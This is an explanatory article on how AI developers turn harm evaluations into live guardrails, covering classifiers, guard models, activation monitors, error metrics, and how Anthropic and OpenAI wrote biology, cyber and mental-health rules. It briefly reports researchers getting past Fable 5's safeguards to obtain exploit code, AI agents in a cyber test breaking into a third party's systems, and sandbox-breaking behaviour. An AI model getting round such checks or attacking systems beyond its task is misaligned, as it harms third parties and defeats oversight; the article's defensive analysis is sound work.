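# Turning evaluations of language model harms into deployed safety guardrails

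## What guardrails are and how they differ from evaluations

AI developers use the word "guardrail" for a system that acts on requests to a language model, and on its answers, while people are using it. A guardrail may block a request, send it to a different model or change how the model replies. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, describes guardrails as programmable rules that sit between the user and the model. A harm evaluation is a test in which developers give the model a chosen set of prompts and measure how often, or how capably, it produces a defined kind of harm. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run both, and often build a guardrail because of what an evaluation found. "Safeguard" is a broader term that covers guardrails, the model's training, limits on who gets access, and review after the fact.

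### One request through a deployed chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a laboratory experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The user may well be working on a vaccine. The request is dual use, meaning the answer could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Several mechanisms act on the request in turn.

A classifier scores the request first. This model estimates how likely a text is to break the developer's policy, the written rule on what to catch and what to let through. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. When a biology classifier flags a request, the system normally reruns it on a less capable model and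 tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler response, in which the company adds instructions to the model's prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, to refuse disallowed biological, chemical and cybersecurity requests. It also trained the model to follow a stricter boundary, which the company can switch on in high-risk cases, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For biology, the company trains these refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input.

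As the answer streams onto the screen, it is also checked in Astra's higher-risk uses by a classifier that monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to each word. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the stream pauses while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or stops. Every conversation also goes through a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends only those to a "safety reasoner", a language model that places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The answer to an ordinary user's virus question could easily be blocked at this stage, since OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the help it restricts beyond the model's own refusals.

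Review continues after a conversation ends. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose activity that looks harmless one message at a time, such as an automated influence campaign. Some findings lead to action on the account. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It may then monitor the account more closely, prompt the user to apply for trusted access (looser guardrails for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked), or ban the account. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field.

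The company justifies stacking layers, at least in biology, by arguing that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one answer that gets past one layer matters less. This argument is reasonable for weapons programmes but much weaker for harms that a single answer can cause, such as telling someone in crisis how to end their life.

### Why an evaluation cannot serve as a guardrail

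Evaluations and guardrails both have to determine whether an answer is harmful, but they judge different cases. OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks for Astra around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also ran the benchmarks without system-level safeguards, to see how the model behaves on its own. The failure rate is therefore much higher than the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong, and it doesn't measure how well the guardrails work, because they were not running.

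Guardrails also have to work faster than evaluations. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude models grade the answers and people check the grades, with no user waiting. A guardrail has to judge every message during the conversation. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one such system in production. It reads a prompt whose long opening is the same from request to request, and gives its verdict as a single token (roughly, a word fragment). Its engineers made it fast enough partly by reusing the computation for the shared opening. Guardrails can still take a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) put safety reasoning at up to 16% of all the company's computing in some launches.

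A guardrail's mistakes affect people even when the same mistakes would cancel out in an evaluation. Suppose a grader in an evaluation wrongly marks five harmful answers as harmless and five harmless ones as harmful. The measured rate of harm is still correct. A guardrail that makes the same ten mistakes lets five harmful answers through and blocks five people who did nothing wrong. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

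An evaluation can show that a guardrail is needed. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, the company built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

### Capability, answer and harm in the world

How far such a finding applies depends on what the test measured. Most evaluations measure only one of three things: harmful capabilities, meaning what the model could do; harmful answers, meaning what it actually tells users; or harm in the world, meaning what happens to people or property afterwards.

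Astra illustrates the difference between a model's capability and its answers. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures capability at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company ran the test under Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access setting for security defenders. On prompts that test the model's answers by trying to trick it into disallowed cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other figures in the system card show that capability and answers can differ within one model. When asked to write proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

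Neither kind of score measures damage. OpenAI's example of damage is what it calls the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, AI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into a third party's systems. Astra was not involved, but the incident shows that a test can cause the harm it is meant to anticipate.

A user can assemble an attack from steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts, as OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model. A test that grades single answers would pass each step. The answers a model does not refuse also vary considerably in how risky they are, according to SecureBio, an outside group that tested OpenAI's biology safeguards.

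Developers often have to act on what a model can do, without knowing how many people will misuse it. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its assessments found that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning help they could not find elsewhere. Those assessments could not show how many users would try to build a weapon. Anthropic justified the block by the harm that one successful attempt might cause, and accepted that it would also block many legitimate biologists in the meantime.

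### Counting the mistakes

A guardrail can make two kinds of error, and the usual measures all come from one table. The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 requests, 100 of which break the policy.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

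Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. People often confuse the last two, but in this example 36% of the flags are wrong even though the guardrail flags only 5% of harmless requests. Harmful requests usually make up far less than a tenth of real traffic, which makes precision much lower at the same false positive rate.

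F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which here is 0.71. Researchers like it because they can use it to rank systems. For example, OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of about 83% for its larger guard model on one public test set and 79% on another. But F1 hides the trade-off that matters most to users, between catching harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. Suppose a setting that flags fewer requests catches 64 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 16 harmless ones. Its F1 is also 0.71, but it blocks 29 fewer harmless requests and lets 16 more harmful ones through. No formula can determine which of the two settings a developer should prefer.

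SecureBio's results for OpenAI's biology safeguards are a real example of this trade-off. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for Sol. In the table's terms, recall rose by about 17 points and the false positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%.

These numbers also depend on the kind of harm, so a single recall figure on a product page is nearly useless if it doesn't say which harm was tested. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. It caught 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test in which planted text is used to try to hijack an AI agent, it caught 54% of violations and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases.

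### IBM's detectors, used for both jobs

Some developers use the same tool for evaluation and live filtering. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2024) gives the fullest account, describing IBM's library of small classifiers. Each detects one problem, such as explicit hate, implicit hate, stigma, disguised advice to do something dangerous, answers unfaithful to their source, or attempts to manipulate the model. The detectors are far smaller than most language models, with about 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and many run without a graphics processor. IBM used them to clean training data for its Granite models, score models on safety benchmarks, and filter answers in an internal laboratory with more than 25,000 users.

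In live use, users of the laboratory found that the implicit-hate detector kept flagging innocuous text. Its training data covered a narrow range of writing, and it made confident errors on other styles. A separate comparison with human and AI judges showed that the detectors also did poorly on long answers, because their training examples were mostly short. One remedy was to let the detector abstain whenever a statistical test could not rule out either label, which raised F1 on the remaining cases by 3%. This is a clear gain for an evaluation, because the grader can set doubtful cases aside, but a guardrail still has to handle them.

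Achintalwar and colleagues acknowledge that whether a remark about foreigners' values stigmatises anyone depends on who makes it, to whom and where, while a detector processes only the words. Using the same detector for filtering and evaluation makes this worse. If it misses some form of contempt, the filter lets that form through and the benchmark doesn't count it, so the model looks safe in a respect that neither has checked.

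### History: from toxicity filters to guard models

That circularity had already done damage with an older tool, Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scored comments from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", meaning roughly rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Newspapers used it to moderate comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers then used it both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and concluded that this double role rewarded errors instead of catching them. The scores also assumed an even split of toxic and harmless text, unlike any real comment section. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. Rescoring one standard set of prompts with a later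 version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The service shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Later moderation services covered more kinds of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's service, which covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

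These tools were poorly suited to chatbots. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, argued that none of them separated the risk in a user's question from the risk in the AI's reply, and that each enforced a fixed policy that developers could not adapt. The paper introduced a language model, also called Llama Guard, that takes a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories violated. Developers can try a different policy by editing the list. Such models are now called guard models.

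### Kinds of guardrail in 2026

Older kinds of guardrails are still used alongside newer ones. Matching against lists is probably the simplest. For example, Anthropic compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Programmable frameworks such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails let a developer write rules that keep a chatbot on its topic or stop it from running dangerous code. Small classifiers are still used because they need little compute. *OneShield* (2025) describes IBM's later system, which runs its detectors in parallel, so the total delay is only that of the slowest one.

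Guard models increasingly read the policy each time they classify content, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests this skill by asking a model to report which rules a conversation broke. It uses invented concepts so that the model cannot rely on what it has already learned to treat as unsafe. Reading the policy each time makes a guard model more flexible, but OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model.

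The newest kind reads the main model's internal activations, as Astra's streaming check does. *PGuard* (2026) offers a version for other developers' models. It gives each token a risk score, and the deployer decides whether to report, interrupt or steer the answer. Such a detector needs access to the model's internals, which a business renting a model over the internet normally lacks. It also does not carry over from one model to the next because activation patterns differ, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

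## Turning a measured harm into a written rule

Before a developer can build any kind of guardrail, someone has to write down what it should catch. An evaluation produces a result such as "the model wrote a working exploit in 88% of attempts", but a classifier needs a rule it can apply to a single message from a stranger. Turning the result into a rule takes a series of judgements, and the test score determines very few of them.

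### The steps from result to policy

The first step is to name a specific harm, such as "the answer agrees with a user's delusion," rather than a topic like "mental health." Two people reading the same conversation might then agree on whether the harm occurred. Anthropic considers whether a possible harm is physical, psychological, economic, societal or a loss of individual autonomy, and how likely and widespread the misuse would be. These considerations aren't a formal grading system, so two reviewers could apply them carefully and still rank the same harm differently.

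Rule writers need to judge severity and uplift together. A model that retells a textbook account of a famous computer worm gives an attacker nothing new, however destructive the worm was, but one that finds an unknown flaw in a popular browser may give the attacker information that no search engine could provide.

A guardrail may be the wrong remedy even for a serious harm. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to learn when Claude might give outdated information. In response, it added a banner pointing users to an authoritative source on voting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes different remedies for different harms in the same model. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed for approved users. In tests before release, some answers about suicide and self-harm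 had got worse. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, but it added classifiers for hacking. The difference makes sense because Anthropic wants the model to answer suicidal users well, whereas a very good answer to a hacking request is itself harmful.

If the developer chooses a guardrail, it writes down what is in scope and what is not. When Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it described the benign uses in detail and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then generated new training data from the text and retrained the classifier. An exception the writers forget is therefore likely to be missing from the training data too.

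Borderline examples help find gaps in a written rule. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy, for instance, prohibits debugging malware but treats reverse-engineering malware as benign. Someone who asks why a malicious program keeps crashing on a test machine might be an analyst studying it or its author repairing it. If the rule's writers don't decide whether to allow that request, the people labelling the training data will have to decide, probably inconsistently.

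Outside specialists can then check the draft. Anthropic works with experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, who identify areas of concern and help test the policies against the model's answers to difficult prompts. If the experts disagree about an example, the writers may have to redefine the harm.

### Why Anthropic blocked most of biology

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic extended the rule to most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might seek help with very dangerous research and because models had become better at practical scientific work.

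The model had not crossed the formal threshold that would most obviously justify this change. Anthropic's safety policy defines two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic was already applying CB-1 protections to its recent models. It concluded that the new model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

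The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the six pairs included an expert in plant disease. Two of the other three beat all the expert pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

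With only six pairs, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if the two groups were equally good. But Anthropic's concern doesn't depend on the generalists being better. It is enough that the model removed the experts' advantage, and that explanation fits the result well.

Anthropic's launch announcement used a different example, in which models had to predict whether altered versions of a virus that carries gene therapies would still form a working outer shell. Mythos-class models outperformed an AI model built specifically for proteins, using only their biological reasoning. But every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward also beat the protein model, which weakens the case for a new rule. These included Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic chose to answer the biology questions it blocked on Fable. When the researchers supplied potentially misleading training data,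 however, the other models' predictions got worse and Mythos 5's did not.

Other results suggested a lower risk. In a trial with five three-person teams, non-experts reported moderate to high uplift on most steps of planning a catastrophic scenario, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Experts who probed the model found that it rarely produced new ideas and that its assessments of its own designs were too optimistic. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

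The company still chose a broad rule, partly because legitimate and dangerous biology can involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. A narrower rule would have to separate such work from weapons research, and Anthropic estimated that developing one before launch would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The rule was therefore broad partly because of the release schedule, as well as the measured danger. Anthropic narrowed the rule in August, but *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks in November.

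### Four categories of cybersecurity request

The cybersecurity results were less ambiguous. In a test built with Mozilla, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in Mozilla's Firefox browser into full working exploits in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so the figure overstates what the model could do to a real user's computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them, but the simulated networks in its tests had no defenders responding.

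Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, which covers models that give meaningful help but still need people to run a large operation. As in biology, it added broad blocks anyway. But it did not want to block all security work, since defenders also need to find and fix flaws, so it wrote a policy with four categories. The table gives mild examples of each, with the treatment Anthropic described for Fable 5.

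| Category | What puts a request there | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, denial-of-service attacks | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Ordinary work for security professionals that imitates an attack | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development | Block until the company can better limit access to trusted users |
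| Low-risk dual use | Usually defensive | Scanning publicly accessible systems, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a certificate | Allow, and count any block as a probable false positive |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as ways of avoiding detection by security software. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. A classifier can apply this rule more easily than one with an exception for well-meaning users, but it will block some people who are doing their jobs.

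The policy also lists topics that belong to none of the four categories, including cheating in games, solving captchas, and scams that involve no malware. Some of these have their own classifiers, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. The list prevents a labelling problem that would otherwise be common. The cyber policy prohibits a phishing message that delivers malware, while a different rule covers a message that tricks someone into sending money, even though the two might share most of their wording.

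On Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Fable, the classifiers target only the prohibited and high-risk categories, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. A port scan does the same harm whichever model helps with it. Anthropic says the extra blocking on Fable is meant to let fewer high-risk requests through by mistake, and such a mistake can do more harm when the model is better at hacking.

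### Whether other models can already do it

A request to find a software flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find that flaw, and as low-risk if they can. The reasoning is that defenders benefit from finding flaws, and blocking Fable from finding one protects hardly anyone if an attacker can use another model.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a model had found the flaw before any other tool could, it would have greatly helped an attacker. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output from a model today provides no uplift.

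The company had to apply this test to a real incident within days of Fable's launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then tried other models on the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 also found them, and every model Anthropic tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

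The measured uplift did not determine the rule in this case. By Anthropic's own test, the incident involved little or no uplift, but the company still worked with the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

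The test also suits an investigation better than a live guardrail. Anthropic had two weeks to compare models on known flaws. A classifier has to judge a request to check code for security problems before anyone knows what the code contains, and the request looks the same whether the code has a beginner's mistake or a flaw only a leading expert could find. The right answer also changes whenever another company releases a better model. If several developers adopt the same test, each release gives the others a reason to loosen their rules, even if none would have chosen the combined result.

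### OpenAI's mental-health taxonomies

In 2025, OpenAI was working to improve ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, some of whom were getting bad ones. Blocking would not have solved this problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process as defining the problem, measuring it, having outside experts check the definitions, changing the model and product, and measuring again.

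OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, for three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide and self-harm, and those that suggest emotional reliance on the chatbot. The guides describe what such conversations look like and which answers are desirable. For example, if a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model should take the fear seriously without agreeing with the belief. Such a rule covers the model's answer as well as the user's request, so the model can follow it and keep talking to the user.

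OpenAI also estimated how common these conversations were. The table lists those estimates with three measures of the update the company released on October 3, 2025. The test scores compare GPT-5 before and after the update, the clinicians compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o, and the last column is OpenAI's estimate for real conversations.

| | Weekly users | Messages | Test answers meeting the policy | Undesired answers, rated by clinicians | Non-compliant answers in live use |
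|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% → 92% | 39% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% → 91% | 52% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 97% | 42% fewer | 80% fewer |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at about 1.2 million people. The two figures for suicide measure slightly different things. The share of users counts conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

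OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. Suppose that 500 of every million messages, or 0.05%, contain signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other messages would flag about 900 in total. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.09%, almost double the true rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages instead, the estimate would rise to 0.14% for the same messages.

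The improvement in test scores also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), like the Astra system card, warns that OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. Choosing cases this way can exaggerate the change between models as well as the error rate. For example, an old and a new model might each fail one conversation in ten, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 90%, even though neither is safer than the other.

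Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of OpenAI's improvement came from this effect, but the largest gains were on the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance. Scores on the existing self-harm tests rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions. However, OpenAI had been working on self-harm for longer, which would leave less room to improve. The clinicians' ratings and the estimates from live use both suggest the update helped, though by less than the jump from 27% to 92% implies.

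### What the clinicians agreed on

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers for the comparison with GPT-4o. OpenAI found that experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

That range makes the clinicians' agreement look stronger than it is, because two raters will often agree by chance. If each independently marked half of the answers as undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time, and if each marked a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time. How much the clinicians agreed beyond chance therefore depends on how often they rated answers as undesirable. OpenAI describes their reliability as fair.

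The disagreement also limits what the automated scores mean. A score of 92% means that an automated grader found most answers consistent with OpenAI's taxonomy, not that 92% of clinicians, or any particular clinician, would approve of them. OpenAI also used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, which risks the same circularity as with Perspective API.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) observes that most tests in this field had concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria set in advance. It presents a benchmark, made with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships. A developer who writes rules only from emergency tests may know little about how those rules affect everyone else who talks about their feelings.

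### Where written rules go wrong

Some categories are too vague for human labellers, let alone a classifier. OpenAI's taxonomy for emotional reliance covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, but the conversation may not contain the evidence. A person who talks to ChatGPT every evening could be avoiding their friends, or could have just come home from seeing them. Labellers who have to guess will disagree, and the classifier will learn from their guesses. Makers of guard models also divide up harms differently, so a category's name alone doesn't show what it covers.

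In other cases the rule is clear but covers the wrong thing. Anthropic's first biology rule for Fable was fairly easy to apply, because a classifier can usually tell whether a question is about biology. But the rule used the topic as a proxy for the danger, so people who wanted help with lab results or symptoms also lost access to the stronger model. Measuring a classifier against such a policy would not expose the problem, because if the policy covers all of biology, blocking a question about a blood test counts as correct.

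A broad proxy can also lead a company to accuse people wrongly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean that a user has violated the policy. Yet Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, quotes an error message from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saying that a blocked request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Helton applied for looser safeguards, and Anthropic approved the application for dual-use security work a few days later. Developers can avoid this confusion by writing two rules, one for what users may do and a wider one for what the guardrail blocks.

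Rules that depend on intent are the hardest to apply. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk security work differs from an attack in who is doing it and what authorisation they have. A request contains no reliable evidence of either, since anyone can claim to have permission. Biology has the same problem, because sophisticated groups can present weapons work as ordinary research. Anyone could use an exception for vaccine researchers by claiming to be one.

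In cybersecurity, Anthropic checks the person instead of interpreting the request. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, a company's internal penetration testing team must provide evidence of the company's security programme and the testers' experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of three tiers, which covers defensive work, so a penetration tester without an organisation cannot get the same access as a company's team. Verification cannot establish what an approved user will do, and Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. It also prohibits requests with stated malicious intent in every tier, but this rule does not stop users who leave their intent unstated.

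Identity checks would do little to protect someone who is thinking about suicide and presents a question as research for a novel. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research group, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better than older ones to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. A model can't reliably apply a rule that depends on whether the novel is real, because it has no way to check. Developers can instead specify which details the model should leave out of any story, and accept that some novelists will find the answers less useful.

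## Choosing what happens when a request is flagged

After defining what a guardrail should catch, a developer has to choose what happens when it flags a request. Refusing is the most familiar response, but the developer can also log the request, answer part of it, hand it to another model or bring in a person. This choice also affects harmless users, because requests flagged by mistake get the same treatment as those flagged correctly.

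### The range of responses

| Response | What speaks for it | What a mistaken flag costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Interrupts nobody, and can reveal patterns across conversations | Some privacy |
| Show crisis help | Quick, and can accompany a full answer | An irrelevant phone number |
| Answer without the harmful detail | Leaves the user with something useful | A vaguer answer, perhaps with no sign that anything is missing |
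| Switch to another model | Still produces a complete answer | A weaker answer, or a change of tone |
| Pause the conversation | Gives the user or a second check time to decide | A delay |
| Refuse | Withholds everything | No answer, and perhaps an implied accusation |
| Refer to a human reviewer | A person can weigh context that a classifier misses | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Act on the account | Stops someone who keeps trying | Loss of the whole service |

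Logging suits a guardrail that its developer does not yet trust, but in an emergency it helps only if somebody reads the log in time.

Companies usually combine several responses to flagged requests. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several for people in distress. ChatGPT is trained to direct users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Classifiers block answers that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who have not logged in. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests a break. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police.

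Human review like this can only cover rare cases. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers, not counting false positives.

### Why the response comes before the threshold

A guardrail's threshold is the score above which it acts. Developers can't set it sensibly until they know what the action is, because the action determines how serious each mistake is.

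The detector for suicidal thinking in the earlier example correctly flags 400 of every million messages and wrongly flags another 500. If a flag brings up a crisis line, 500 messages show a phone number nobody needed, which seems acceptable for reaching the other 400. If a flag ends the conversation, the detector cuts people off 500 times for no reason. If it alerts a parent, hundreds of families could get a false alarm. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of such rare conversations, but how many it can reasonably tolerate depends on what happens to the people it flags.

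A developer can make this comparison with rough numbers. If missing one harmful request is as bad as refusing 20 harmless ones, refusing makes sense when the probability of harm is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the developer would accept 1,000 needless crisis messages to avoid one miss, showing the message makes sense when that probability is above about 0.1%. This assumes the two responses prevent harm equally well, which they usually don't. A crisis message may not change what a person does next, so the choice of response also affects how much harm a correct flag prevents.

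Developers also have to decide whether to charge for blocked requests. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it in some categories, including biology, but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it does so in the categories with its lowest false positive rates. Charging for cybersecurity blocks would mean billing more people for requests that were blocked by mistake.

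### Answering without the harmful detail

A developer deciding whether to refuse a dual-use request has to guess who is asking. A partial answer can avoid the guess, because the same general explanation is safe to give to a vaccine researcher or an attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5, launched in August 2025, with a method it calls safe completions. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, which may mean giving a high-level answer instead of risky detail. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the approach as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where it is safe to do so. For example, if someone asks why a virus experiment keeps failing, the model might explain in general how laboratories look for contamination, but not troubleshoot work on that virus.

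The model learns to give safe completions during training, so they don't depend on a separate classifier flagging the request. They help less when the full answer consists of dangerous detail. For example, a scientist who already knows how to check for contamination gets no more from a general explanation than from a refusal.

People seem to prefer partial answers to refusals, at least on first reading. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four simulated chatbots, covering offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two neutral questions, and the researchers assigned them an innocent motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. For instance, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book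 or a person looking for material to use against a particular group.

GPT-4o had written the answers in advance, in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information ("redirection"), a vague partial answer and a full answer. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Every other style lowered positive ratings such as helpfulness, but partial answers lowered them less than half as much as flat refusals did. Redirections and refusals that gave a reason fell between the two. How well an answer matched the participant's expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor, and the assigned motive explained almost none.

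Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting intent. This goes beyond their evidence, which covers only how users feel. The researchers had checked that all the answers were harmless, so the study could not show whether partial answers keep dangerous details from people who want them. The participants were also acting out a motive, possibly half-heartedly, and could not ask follow-up questions.

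Another problem with the winning style, partial answers, is that they were deliberately vague and did not admit to leaving anything out. Participants gave lower ratings to redirection, the closest honest alternative, which openly declined before offering related information. Partial answers may therefore have done better partly because users did not notice that they were incomplete. This hardly matters for a list of jokes, but someone who follows incomplete instructions for handling a chemical could get hurt. A developer can tell users what an answer omits, but should probably expect lower ratings for doing so.

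### How models word their refusals

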